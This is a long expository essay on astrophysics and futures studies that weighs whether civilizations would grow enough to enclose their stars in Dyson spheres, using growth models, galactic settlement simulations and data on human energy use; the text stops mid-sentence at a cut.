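Faster growth and slower ships both make the cage smaller. The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner made a similar calculation in 1975, when the world's population was growing by 2% a year, and found that humanity would reach a limit of about 160 light-years around the year 2500. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) repeated the calculation with growth rates of 0.87% to 1.23%. That moved the limit out to between 230 and 330 light-years and the date to between 2900 and 3400. They note that the cage's radius is proportional to the speed of the ships. With growth of 1% a year, the radius is 30 light-years for ships at a tenth of the speed of light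 and 3 light-years for ships at a hundredth, which is less than the distance to the nearest star.

The calculation is sound, but the limit comes too late to prevent a Dyson sphere. At the stellar density that Mullan and Haqq-Misra use, about 450,000 stars lie within 300 light-years. If a civilization's energy use grew 1% a year, it would match the Sun's output 1,300 years before it matched the output of 450,000 Suns. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) puts the limits in the same order, with a "Dyson Limit" at the Sun's total output and a later "Asimov Limit" where further growth would require expanding faster than light. A civilization with very slow ships would be confined to its home system, where steady growth would bring its energy use up to its star's output.

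The geometry does not imply a collapse either. Territory with a radius of 1,000 light-years can still grow by 0.3% a year, and at 10,000 light-years it can grow by 0.03%. McInnes supposed that a civilization reaching the limit would either collapse or agree to stop growing. According to Wiley, McInnes accepted that a civilization would avoid the collapse if its growth slowed logistically. Wright and colleagues add that the collapse depends on a shared economy, which settlements many light-years apart would be unlikely to have.

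### What a large, rich population needs

A reason for growth to stop below the star's output has to apply at a level of energy use much closer to our own. Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues (2024) came across one in *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature*, while studying whether a future space telescope could recognize solar panels on a distant planet. They first had to estimate how many panels a civilization would want.

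They assumed that a solar farm yields 5.4 watts per square metre of ground, as such farms do now. Covering all of Earth's land would then supply about 800 terawatts. For a high standard of living, they used 75 gigajoules per person per year, or about 2,400 watts of continuous power. They took this figure from Jackson and colleagues, who found in 2022 that human well-being may stop improving beyond it.

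| Case | Energy use per year (exajoules) | Share of Earth's land under panels |
|---|---|---|
| The world in 2022 | 604 | 2.4% |
| 10 billion people at a high standard of living | 750 | 3% |
| 30 billion people at a high standard of living | 2,250 | 8.9%, about the area of China and India |
| Upper case for the telescope calculation | 5,840 | 23%, about the area of Africa |

Thirty billion people living comfortably would need about 7 × 10¹³ watts, roughly two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output. The world's 2018 energy supply would reach that level in less than two doublings, but would take 44 to match the Sun's output. Even if solar panels covered 23% of the land, they would be hard to detect from afar. Kopparapu and colleagues calculate that a space telescope with an 8-metre mirror would have to watch a planet 33 light-years away for several hundred hours to detect the panels, even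 if they were facing us.

The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 75 gigajoules. The world's 8 billion people already averaged about that much in 2022, so the calculation assumes that energy use becomes more equal but the average never rises. People in the United States use more than three times as much. Well-being may level off at 75 gigajoules, but people who can afford more energy evidently use more.

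The estimate also depends on population. At 75 gigajoules each, the Sun could supply 1.7 × 10²³ people, so modest needs keep total energy use low only if the population stops growing. Most United Nations projections put its peak at about 10 billion. The estimate is therefore a good answer to Dyson's Malthusian argument of 1960, provided that people keep choosing small families after they can live in space. Kopparapu and colleagues accordingly conclude that other civilizations may not have to expand "for reasons of subsistence".

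The case for levelling off is weaker against the argument that energy is useful for almost anything. Kopparapu and colleagues doubt that even huge physics experiments or travel near the speed of light would take a large share of a star's output, but they do not discuss computers, which could use all of it. They describe the disagreement as being about whether living things evolve to use as much energy as their surroundings offer, or only as much as gives them the best existence. They lean towards the second view and say that ecologists could help settle the matter.

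In *A Qualitative Classification of Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2020), Valentin Ivanov and colleagues challenged the premise that more is better, which they found in Kardashev's scale. They instead ranked civilizations by how they deal with their environment. The simplest use it as they find it, more advanced ones alter it to suit themselves, still more advanced ones alter themselves to suit it, and the most advanced merge with it. In principle, a civilization could advance on this scale without increasing its energy supply, but with no other civilization to observe, nobody can say how often that happens.

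### Ten scenarios for the next thousand years

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) develops ten scenarios for human civilization 1,000 years from now, with methods that companies and governments use for long-range planning. The aim was to avoid extrapolating a growth curve.

The researchers began with the most basic ways in which societies can differ. An economy can have scarce or plentiful resources. One person, a few people, everybody or nobody can rule. Society can be a hierarchy or a loose network. These options give 16 combinations, and the researchers made a similar grid for technology. They discarded contradictory combinations and merged similar ones, which left ten. For each of the ten, they worked out how people would meet their needs, and from that what technology an astronomer elsewhere could detect.

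In three of the ten scenarios, civilization is stable and does not grow. In two, it has collapsed and then stabilized, and in one it alternates between growth and collapse. In the other four, it is still growing after 1,000 years, but only one of these has growth fast enough that it could lead to expansion to other stars.

A later paper, *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* (2025), lists how much energy each civilization uses and how far from Earth it can gather resources. The table converts the energy figures into multiples of present use.

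| Scenario | Energy use (present = 1) | Region within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 0.05 | Earth |
| Restoration | 0.5 | Earth |
| Golden Age | 1.3 | Venus to Neptune |
| Ouroboros | 3 | Earth to the Moon |
| Big Brother is Watching | 3 | Venus to Neptune |
| Out of Eden | 3 | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind |
| Transhumanism | 5 | Venus to the Kuiper Belt |
| Wild West | 13 | Earth to the asteroid belt |
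| Sword of Damocles | 30 | Venus to the Kuiper Belt |
| Deus Ex Machina | 17,000 | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind |

Only Deus Ex Machina passes Type I, which the paper sets at about 10¹⁶ watts. Even that civilization uses less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that the scenarios are not predictions and assign no probabilities to them, so the count of scenarios does not imply a nine-in-ten chance that humanity will stay below Type I. The number of scenarios of each kind depends on how the researchers drew up their grids and which combinations they merged. They also left out futures in which humans have died out.

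A thousand years is too short to test Dyson's argument. Growing from present energy use to the level of Deus Ex Machina in that time takes a steady increase of just under 1% a year, the rate that Dyson and Kardashev assumed. A civilization following Dyson's schedule would therefore look much like Deus Ex Machina after 1,000 years, and would need about 2,100 more to match the Sun's output. The absence of an enclosed star among the ten civilizations neither supports nor undermines his argument.

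The scenarios are more useful for separating how far a civilization reaches from how much energy it uses, which Kardashev's scale ties together. In the Golden Age scenario, people draw on resources from Venus to Neptune while using only a third more energy than we do now. The later paper makes this point with a "luminosity limit", the most starlight a civilization could collect within its reach. All ten scenarios fall below it. The paper gives the limit as E ≈ 10^13.4 × R^1.5, where E is in joules per year and R is in metres. This formula is only a line fitted through Kardashev's types, and it can be far off between them. At Earth's distance from the Sun, it gives about 1.5 × 10³⁰ joules a year, some 8,000 times less than a Dyson sphere of that size would collect. The true limit is higher, so the ten civilizations would fall below it too.

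### Burnout and awakening

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, offer a more definite account of why growth should end. They start from research on cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found in 2007 that wages, patents, crime and total energy consumption all rise faster than population. Doubling a city's size more than doubles them. The growth equation that goes with this finding has the form

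dN/dt = aN^β − bN,

where N is the population, a and b are constants, and β is about 1.2 for several of these quantities. If β were exactly 1, growth would be ordinary exponential growth. With β above 1, a large enough city grows at an ever-increasing rate, and the equation gives it an infinite population at a definite date. Since no real city can get there, it must run short of resources and shrink, unless some innovation changes the constants and starts the clock again.

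Each crisis comes sooner than the last, because the time to the next one is proportional to 1/N^(β−1). With β at 1.2, a population 1,000 times larger has a quarter as long. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single city of this kind. Eventually a crisis will arrive before the innovation that could have averted it, and civilization will collapse or fall back, which they call burnout.

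A civilization might see the danger in time and reorganize itself around homeostasis, the steady internal state a living body maintains. After this "homeostatic awakening" it would no longer want to expand. Wong and Bartlett cite small-scale precedents: the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the moratorium on whaling, and the reduction of the world's nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000. In each case people gave up one harmful thing rather than growth itself. Their closest example of a society giving up growth is Bhutan, whose government aims at "Gross National Happiness" instead of economic output, and they concede that it may be a special case.

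Wong and Bartlett also acknowledge that their theory as a whole assumes that cities, a networked planet and alien societies all obey similar equations. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, dispute the step from cities to civilizations. Wong and Bartlett had cited Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá as cities that failed. Jackson and Criado-Perez answer that neighbours and successors took over much of what those cities had built and learned, so human civilization as a whole carried on. They add that governments can learn from one another's crises, and that even the scaling varies, with crime in Indian cities rising more slowly than population. They argue that the chance of continued growth is too large to ignore, but don't claim that it is likely.

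In a 1975 paper, von Hoerner modeled world population with an equation in which the growth rate rose with population. This is the same type of curve, with β equal to 2, and it gave an infinite population in 2026. That year is nearly over, and the population is a little more than 8 billion. Growth slowed without a collapse or a collective decision to stop growing. Mullan and Haqq-Misra attribute this to birth rates falling as living conditions and education improved. Wong and Bartlett allow that a civilization could reach homeostasis by accident. Still, the episode is better evidence that growth can level off peacefully than that runaway growth ends in burnout.

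### A mechanism and a ship

Wright and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that a long-lived civilization will stabilize its population, but they object to using this to explain Fact A, the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth. They argue that anyone who does so must name a mechanism that makes fast-growing civilizations collapse, and must also show why it would stop civilizations from sending out ships.

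Haqq-Misra and Baum do little to meet the first demand. They point to resource depletion in general, but many societies on Earth have collapsed without permanently limiting humanity's growth. Wright and colleagues add that once a species has a self-sufficient colony on another world, the colony could even repopulate the home planet after a disaster.

Brendan Mullan co-wrote that critique. Four years later, he and Haqq-Misra called the sustainability solution "a compelling possibility" and proposed a mechanism for it. Waste heat warms a planet whatever the energy source, so a civilization confined to its planet must stop increasing its energy use or overheat. This is basic physics and applies to any species, which makes it a much better candidate mechanism than burnout. But the limit applies only on the planet. Mullan and Haqq-Misra themselves mention the alternative of leaving Earth alone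 and starting on a Dyson swarm, and an overheating planet would be a reason for a species that still wanted to grow to do that.

The argument from needs avoids the difficulty because it does not involve a collapse. If species stop growing when they have enough, there is no need to explain what destroys those that continue. Accounting for Fact A would still require an explanation of why none continue. But a Dyson sphere is not inevitable if even one spacefaring species could be content with less.

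The sustainability argument cannot show that slow-growing civilizations would send out no ships, and Haqq-Misra and Baum barely try to. They write that a slow-growing humanity could still colonize space, and they recommend searching our solar system for probes from slow-growing civilizations. Wright and colleagues compare the settlement of the galaxy to the first human migrations out of Africa. Any one band might have stayed small or died out, but the number of bands could increase as long as there was empty land within walking distance. In the researchers' model, each colony needs to launch only one ship every 10,000 years, for any reason.

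Sustainability therefore does not explain why nobody has come here. It is a much stronger objection to Dyson's claim, because ships and settlements need not use much energy. Suppose settlers reached 100 billion stars, and 30 billion people around each had the standard of living Kopparapu and colleagues describe. If no colony went beyond that, all these people together would use about 2% of the output of a single star like the Sun.

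## The case that spread is slow, patchy or frugal

A species can settle other stars without using much of their light. Researchers have modeled how long settling the galaxy would take and whether it would leave gaps. Others have looked for ways an advanced civilization might spread, or wait, using very little energy.

### Settlement as diffusion

Michael Hart and the physicist Frank Tipler calculated that ships slower than light could cross the galaxy in about 650,000 years. That figure leaves little time for stops, which settlers would make. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1978 simulation by Eric Jones in which only planets with large populations sent out ships. The frontier moved at 6% of the ships' speed, so with ships travelling at a tenth of light speed, it would take about 17 million years to cross the galaxy.

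In 1981 William Newman and Carl Sagan treated settlement as diffusion, the process that spreads a drop of ink through still water. In the simplest equation for a population that grows as it diffuses, which the biologist R. A. Fisher used in 1937 for the spread of a gene, the frontier moves at speed

v = 2√(γD),

where γ is the population's growth rate and D measures how far and how often its members move. If growth is 100 times slower, the frontier moves ten times more slowly. With no growth at all there is no steady frontier. The settlers thin out as they go, and travelling ten times as far takes them 100 times as long.

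According to Wright and colleagues, Newman and Sagan's more elaborate equation gives a settlement time of about 10⁸ years if civilizations live long and their populations grow considerably, but up to about 10¹⁰ years, roughly the age of the galaxy, if populations do not grow. Newman and Sagan thought slow growth was more likely. They reasoned that a civilization has to grow slowly to last, and that one that grows slowly has little reason to settle neighbouring stars. They also assumed that every civilization eventually stops founding colonies.

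The long settlement time therefore comes mainly from the assumption that crowding drives people to the stars. If they leave for other reasons, a population of constant size can keep launching ships. The idea that colonization would end also relies on the monocultural fallacy, because every colony would have to lose interest permanently.

### Colonies that found no others

Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, assumed that ships have a maximum range and that messages between stars take so long that each colony soon develops its own culture. He did not expect "uniformity of motive" (quoted in ScienceAlert), so some colonies found others and some do not. This makes settlement a problem in percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through a porous material.

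Cartin (2014), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood*, describes a model in which stars sit at the points of a regular grid. A founding colony settles all the empty neighbouring stars. Each new colony has a probability p of also being a founder, and its status is fixed permanently on arrival.

A flat grid of 25 stars can illustrate this process, with the home system in the middle and up to four neighbours for each star. A coin toss decides whether each new colony founds others, so p is 1/2. The table shows one possible outcome, with the round in which settlers reached each star and whether the colony there founded others.

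| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | 2, stops | 3, founds | 4, stops |
| empty | 2, stops | 1, founds | 2, founds | 3, stops |
| empty | 1, stops | home | 1, founds | 2, stops |
| empty | empty | 1, stops | 2, founds | 3, founds |
| empty | empty | empty | 3, stops | 4, stops |

Six of the 15 colonies are founders. After the fourth round, no founder has an empty neighbour left, and nine stars on the left stay empty for good because five colonies that never launch a ship block the way to them. Someone living in column A might conclude that the galaxy was deserted, although settlers had reached a neighbouring star.

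Landis used a three-dimensional grid with six neighbours per star, after counting five single, Sun-like stars within 30 light-years of us. On such a grid, the outcome depends on whether p, the share of colonies that are founders, is above or below about 0.312. The critical value is this high because founders often share empty neighbours. If they never did, just over one founder in five colonies might be enough to keep settlement going, since each colony has at most five empty neighbours. Below the critical value, settlement always stops after a limited number of stars. Near it, both settled and empty regions can be any size. Well above it, settlers take nearly every star and leave small voids.

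This explains an empty neighbourhood only for a narrow range of p. A star is certain to stay empty if none of its six neighbours is a founder, and the probability of that is (1 − p)⁶. This is about 9% when p is 1/3, the value Landis chose as an example, but only one in 16,000 when p is 0.8.

The rule that colonies never change is harder to defend. Wiley points out that the voids disappear if a colony can become a founder later, or can die out and leave its world for others to resettle. Landis expects colonies to vary because cultures a few light-years apart drift away from each other. If they do, a single culture will also change over 100,000 years. Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman gave every colony a new chance to launch in each round and allowed up to 26 neighbours. They report that most large voids filled in, in a passage reproduced in Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012).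 The largest void they found after 250,000 years was about 30 light-years across.

Other versions of the model also leave gaps. In *Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects*, Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi (2018) obtained uneven, fractal-like settlement with large empty regions. Cartin replaced the grid with the real positions of 5,481 star systems within 130 light-years of the Sun and varied the ships' range. Ships with a range of about 10 light-years can reach six systems on average, as in the grid. Settlers reached the Sun only for some combinations of range and p, and in others they occupied many systems without reaching it.

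### Stars that drift

Nearly all these models treat the stars as stationary. Stars near the Sun move relative to one another at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so they drift about 10 light-years in 100,000 years and carry any settlers with them.

Wright and colleagues worked out how the drift of stars would affect the spread of a very unambitious civilization. Its ships travel no faster than the stars drift, which is about the speed of our interplanetary probes. Each settled system launches one ship every 10,000 years, each ship can travel at most 33 light-years, and the technology never improves. A voyage to one of the nearest stars takes around 100,000 years, and the home system launches about ten ships in that time. By then other stars have drifted into range, and the colonies, which are also drifting, have begun launching their own ships.

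The settled region spreads like one gas mixing into another, so it has no frontier that crowding could slow or uninterested colonies could block. Wright and colleagues estimate that the civilization fills the galaxy in 10⁸ to 10⁹ years. Stars on steeply tilted orbits, which pass through the galaxy's disc about ten times faster, could speed this up by boosting ships with their gravity.

The motion of stars is a strong objection to models that treat them as fixed. It cuts Newman and Sagan's longest settlement time by a factor of at least ten. It also breaks up Landis's voids, since stars would drift across a gap of 30 light-years in about 300,000 years. But for settlement to spread, settlements must still last long enough to launch ships, and there must be enough worlds where settlers can live.

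### Settlements that die out

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, who include Wright, tested both conditions. They first confirmed that settlement is fast. Even if ships can make only short trips, the fastest stars, which move at about 100 kilometres a second, would carry settlers across the galaxy in 300 million years. One civilization needs only 36 doublings to become 100 billion, so the galaxy has had time to fill unless each doubling takes more than 270 million years.

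They then let settlements die. A settlement counts as dead once it can no longer launch ships, whether because its people are extinct, have run out of resources or have permanently lost interest. Let X be the share of suitable systems that are settled, T_l the average time a settlement takes to launch a ship to a suitable system, and T_s the average life of a settlement. Then

dX/dt = X(1 − X)/T_l − X/T_s,

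and X settles down at 1 − T_l/T_s. If a launch takes 100,000 years and settlements last a million, settlers occupy 90% of suitable systems. If settlements last 125,000 years, the share falls to 20%. If they last less than 100,000, they die faster than they can replace themselves, and the galaxy empties.

Launches take longer when good worlds are rare. The researchers call this the Aurora effect, after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson in which settlers reach a habitable planet and find that they cannot live there. In one of their examples, only 3% of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years. Their formulas give an average wait of about 350,000 years for a launch, with about 65% of suitable systems settled. Even so, a suitable system has roughly a 10% chance of going a million years without settlers.

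In simulations of 10,000 systems, some settlements survived where the formula predicts an empty galaxy. In one run, each settlement lasted 125,000 years but needed 210,000 years to found another, so all of them should have vanished. Some survived where suitable stars happened to lie close together, because neighbours kept resettling systems whose settlements had died out. In a run with a few such clusters, a system had an 89% chance of going at least a million years without settlers.

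The results show that a galaxy can be partly empty long after settlers have crossed it. They are weaker evidence that a particular place would stay empty. In the example where 3% of systems are suitable, the chance that such a place goes ten million years without settlers is less than one in 100 million. The researchers also gave all settlements the same average lifetime and the same ships, but they acknowledge that the fastest spreaders would probably dominate in reality.

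### Ships take little power

None of these models includes energy use, and settlement on this scale needs very little energy. Wright and colleagues note that humanity nearly has the technology to send a ship to another star but is nowhere near capturing a star's whole output.

Their slow ships illustrate the difference. Suppose each ship has a mass of a million tonnes, more than any ocean-going vessel. At 30 kilometres a second its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, so one launch every 10,000 years takes an average of 1.4 megawatts. If ships left all 100 billion settled stars at that rate, the total would be 1.4 × 10¹⁷ watts, less than the sunlight that falls on Earth. Inefficient engines and the climb away from each star's gravity might raise the total a hundredfold, but it would still be a tiny fraction of one star's output.

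A species could therefore fill the galaxy within a billion years without needing a Dyson sphere for travel. Settlement creates more places where one might appear, since each colony is a separate culture that might find another use for its star's light. But a short settlement time alone is not evidence that anyone would build one.

### Quiet machines

Ivliev's programme of 10-kilogram probes is part of a larger proposal called the quiet expansion filter. The proposal concerns civilizations whose AI-controlled machines can mine, build, compute and repair themselves away from the home planet, with little help from living beings. Ivliev estimates that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that stage, but calls this a rough guess.

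Ivliev argues that such a civilization could insure itself against disaster by using a small share of its resources to set up outposts around other stars. Let p be the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, V the value it puts on surviving, and c the resources the outposts require. The outposts are worth sending if pV > c. If the civilization values survival as much as its whole energy budget and the outposts use a ten-millionth of that budget, a risk of more than one in ten million justifies them. The formula assumes that the outposts would work. If they had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of preserving the civilization, the risk would have to exceed one in 10,000, which is still low.

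Each probe that arrived would build two or three more from local material, and within a few million years there might be between a million and a billion outposts. Ivliev expects them to lie dormant for long periods, inspect their own copies and avoid disturbing living worlds. If a billion of them ran on a megawatt each, they would use 10¹⁵ watts in all, about 50 times humanity's energy supply in 2018. Astronomers would have a better chance of finding one on the Moon or an asteroid than of detecting their waste heat. (The proposal is a "filter" because Ivliev thinks that old civilizations of this kind probably never arose near enough to reach us.)

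Ivliev makes a good case that expansion can be quiet, but is less convincing that it would stay quiet. Ivliev rejects the idea that every civilization declines to send probes, because values differ and a small minority would be enough to seed a large region. By the same reasoning, a few outposts among a billion might find a use for more energy, unless the controls on copying held for millions of years.

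### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilization might also save its energy for later. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggested that advanced civilizations are aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. The argument applies to civilizations that want to compute as much as possible. Under Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. Reversible computers can avoid many erasures, but they still need some to correct errors and clear memory.

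The background radiation left over from the early universe will eventually be the coldest place to send the resulting heat. It is now at about 2.7 kelvin and cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, 100 times the present age of the universe, it will fall below a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin that the accelerating expansion sets. A joule used then would erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as one used today.

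On this view, a civilization first expands to secure raw materials, then shuts down nearly everything and waits. A Dyson sphere full of computers would be wasteful if its builders could have stored the energy instead. The plan requires great discipline, and Sandberg and colleagues assume that such civilizations can hold their territory against rivals and have largely solved the problem of coordinating their members. Otherwise, a faction that cared more about the next million years than the next trillion could start using the stored energy at once.

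Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a more basic fault. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, out of the computer, and Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that it must go into the background radiation. It can go into anything that has not yet reached equilibrium. Take a hot object and a cold one. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine that clears the computer's memory and pushes the disorder into the cold object, until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits this can erase is

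(S_max − S)/(k ln 2),

where S is the objects' entropy at the start and S_max the most they can hold. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so waiting gains nothing.

Sandberg and colleagues are right that waiting allows more computation, but only once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature. For matter at temperature T_R under a sky at temperature T, the number of bit erasures is then proportional to T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T). With matter at 300 kelvin, that expression is about 94 under a sky at 3 kelvin and about 9,990 under one at 0.03 kelvin. But a universe full of burning stars is very far from having a single temperature. Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling sky gives a civilization one more reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

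Their correction removes the main reason for a civilization focused on computing to leave starlight unused. A Dyson sphere differs from their ideal engine because it radiates its heat into space and cannot recover it. But stars radiate their energy into space anyway, so using the light first loses nothing that would otherwise be saved, unless the builders could stop the star from shining and keep its fuel.

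### Power from other sources

A civilization with modest energy needs could fuse the hydrogen of its giant planets instead of building collectors around its star. Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2025) consider civilizations that need much more energy and take it from a star's matter rather than its light.

Their mildest case is star-lifting, removing gas from a star to keep it from swelling into a red giant. They estimate that this would take between 2.4 × 10³¹ and 2.4 × 10³³ joules a year, or 0.2% to 20% of the Sun's output, which a swarm of collectors around the star could supply. Star-lifting therefore gives even a population that stopped growing long ago a motive to build a Dyson sphere, if it wants its star to last.

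Haqq-Misra and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Clément Vidal's idea of "stellivores". In some pairs of stars, a dense object such as a white dwarf pulls gas from its companion, and Vidal proposes that a few of these might be living or technological systems feeding on the gas. Some might also expel gas to propel themselves towards their next star. Gravity is enough to explain the flow of gas, so the idea needs evidence that nobody has yet found. Haqq-Misra and colleagues put the average for feeding white dwarfs at 2.4 × 10³⁸ joules a year, some 20,000 times the Sun's output. That seems far too high for a typical case, because a white dwarf that gains a billionth of the Sun's mass each year releases only two or three times as much power as the Sun.

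Matter spiralling into a black hole can release between 6% and about 40% of its mass as energy, compared with 0.7% for hydrogen fusion. Wright and colleagues imagine that some colonies in a settled galaxy might become "energy hogs", quickly using up their stars by feeding them to black holes. Such a colony would have no use for a Dyson sphere, but it would give off even more waste heat than one.

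## Does energy use keep growing? The human record and the heat limit

Dyson's argument requires energy use to double about 45 times, and humans are the only species whose energy use anyone has measured. Human energy use has grown faster than the 1% a year that Dyson assumed. But growth has slowed since the 1960s, and sixty years of good data is too short a record to show whether it will stop. The limit is clearer for a species that stays on its home planet, because nearly all the energy it uses there turns into heat. If human energy use from fuels and reactors grew by 2% a year, that heat alone could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable in about 360 years.

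### A forecast for the 2020s

In a 1975 paper, Sebastian von Hoerner described a population curve that reached infinity in 2026, and he also forecast a food shortage and a dangerous rise in temperature. He calculated that planting all the land on Earth with wheat or a similar crop could feed about 180 billion people, a number his curve passed in 2025. Energy use was growing by 7% a year in Western economies. At that rate, the heat from it would warm the planet by 1 kelvin (1 °C) around 2050, and humanity would need a Dyson sphere by 2400.

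Mullan and Haqq-Misra checked these forecasts in 2018. The 7% figure came from a few rich countries during a boom. They found that energy use worldwide grew by an average of 2.6% a year between 1850 and 2015, and 2.0% between 1975 and 2015. At 7% a year, energy use would have grown almost thirtyfold in the fifty years after 1975, but it grew less than threefold. At 2.6%, the date for a Dyson sphere moves from about 2400 to 3140.

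The food forecast overestimated crop yields at the time and greatly overestimated population growth. Von Hoerner assumed a harvest of 3 tonnes per hectare when the world average for grain was below 2, which would have fed only about 100 billion people. Yields have risen steadily since then, and the population is still far below 100 billion.

The failed population forecast matters more to Dyson's argument than the failed energy forecast. Energy use grew much more slowly than 7%, but still about twice as fast as Dyson assumed. But population growth slowed while harvests were improving, so food shortages cannot explain the slowdown, although Dyson's 1960 argument would require them to.

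### Two curves through sixty years of data

In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) fitted curves to the world's energy use from 1965 to 2024, when it rose from 4.95 to 20.16 terawatts (a terawatt is 10¹² watts). Exponential growth of 2.01% a year fits the data about as well as a straight line that adds 0.244 terawatts each year, roughly the output of 240 large power stations. The line scores 5.5 points better on Gurovich's statistical test, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 18 points, so the test doesn't establish which fits better.

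If energy use grew 2% a year from its 2025 level, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,500 years. If it followed the straight line instead, that would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, which is more than 100,000 times the present age of the universe and far longer than the Sun will last.

When energy use grows in a straight line, its percentage growth keeps falling, because the same yearly addition becomes a smaller share of a larger total. On Gurovich's line, growth falls from about 5% a year in 1965 to 1.2% in 2024. Recent figures lie between that and a steady 2%. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) reports that supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, to just over 600 exajoules, or about 19 terawatts. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts growth in demand at 1.3%. *Global energy demand up 1.3% in 2025, electricity demand up by 3%*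 (Burger, 2026) gives an average of 1.4% for the previous decade. If growth stayed at 1.4%, energy use would match the Sun's output in about 2,200 years, sooner than Dyson's rate implied.

Gurovich concludes that Dyson spheres are unlikely to exist and says the data statistically falsify exponential growth. But the data rule out only steady growth of 1%, and they do so because actual growth was faster, which shortens Dyson's timetable. Gurovich also objects that energy use fell in 2009 and 2020, and that good and bad years tend to come in runs, whereas a smooth exponential curve rises by the same percentage every year. These are fair criticisms of the curve as a description of history, but Dyson's timetable depends only on average growth over many centuries.

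Gurovich acknowledges that the data come from one civilization and that neighbouring years are not independent, so the stated margin of ±0.03 percentage points is too narrow. More data will soon help to distinguish the two curves. By 2050 the line gives about 26 terawatts, while growth of 2% gives about 34. By 2100 the figures are 39 and 91. Even then, nobody could be sure about the next thousand years, because exponential growth could still level off in the 22nd century, or a slowdown could end if a new use for energy arrived.

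### Fewer births and more computers

Total energy use is population multiplied by average energy use per person. Population growth has been slowing for decades. The UN's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the world average at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 around 1990, and counted 63 countries and areas where the population had already peaked. The UN (2024) expected world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

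That peak may come sooner. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect it in 2056. They estimate that the global birth rate fell below the level at which each generation replaces itself in 2026. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on their paper, puts the peak at 9 billion people. It adds that fertility is still falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them.

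Births are falling in rich and poor countries, and in conservative and liberal ones, so the decline does not seem to depend on one culture's values. It undermines the idea that people multiply until they run out of resources. But all these countries trade with one another and share much of the same medicine and media, and the decline is only a few generations old. We cannot use it to predict how people will behave over the thousands of years in Dyson's argument.

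With a steady population, total energy use can grow only if use per person rises. The world average is now about 2.3 kilowatts per person. If total use grew by 2% a year, a population of ten billion would average about 180 kilowatts per person after 230 years.

In several rich countries, energy use per person has been falling. In the United States it peaked in the 1970s and has since dropped by about a fifth, although Americans have become much richer. Part of the drop came from better engines, heating and lighting, and part came from importing goods once made at home. Total use can still rise. In 2025, US energy demand had its second-fastest growth since 2000, excluding recoveries from recessions, which the IEA attributes to data centres, industrial growth and cold weather.

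Some of the worldwide slowdown may also come from how statisticians count energy. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* explains that the usual measure includes all the energy in a fuel, even the part that an engine or power station wastes. The Energy Institute's review puts the wasted share at two-thirds of the world's supply, and notes that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. Switching to electric cars can therefore lower the total without reducing how far people drive. But people can make this saving only once. If engineers eliminated all the waste, supply would fall by two-thirds, and growth of 2% a year would bring it back to the old level in about 55 years.

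Data centres, meanwhile, used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), and they accounted for half of the growth in US electricity use. But *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* puts their share of the world's electricity use at only 1.5% in 2024. At that share, 17% growth adds about a quarter of a percentage point to growth in world electricity use, which was about 3% in 2025.

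The same paper calculates what would happen if growth continued at 15% a year. It attributes this rate to AI, although its data cover all data centres. Data centres would use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, and heat from energy use would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. The 67-year figure is too low because it applies the growth rate of data centres to all of humanity's energy use. If only data centres grew at 15%, the same formula would give about 107 years. The paper also lists reasons growth might slow, including more expensive electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of text for training AI models.

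The rise of computing supports the argument that energy is useful for almost anything, since demand for energy can grow while births fall. It is much weaker evidence of how long growth can last. Any new technology can grow by 15% a year while it is small, and the growth of cars and electric lighting slowed once most people in rich countries had them.

### How energy use heats a planet

Like a Dyson sphere, Earth radiates as much energy as it absorbs, in its case about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If people add heat by burning fuel or running reactors, the planet warms until it radiates that heat as well. The radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the added heat P that causes a warming of ΔT is

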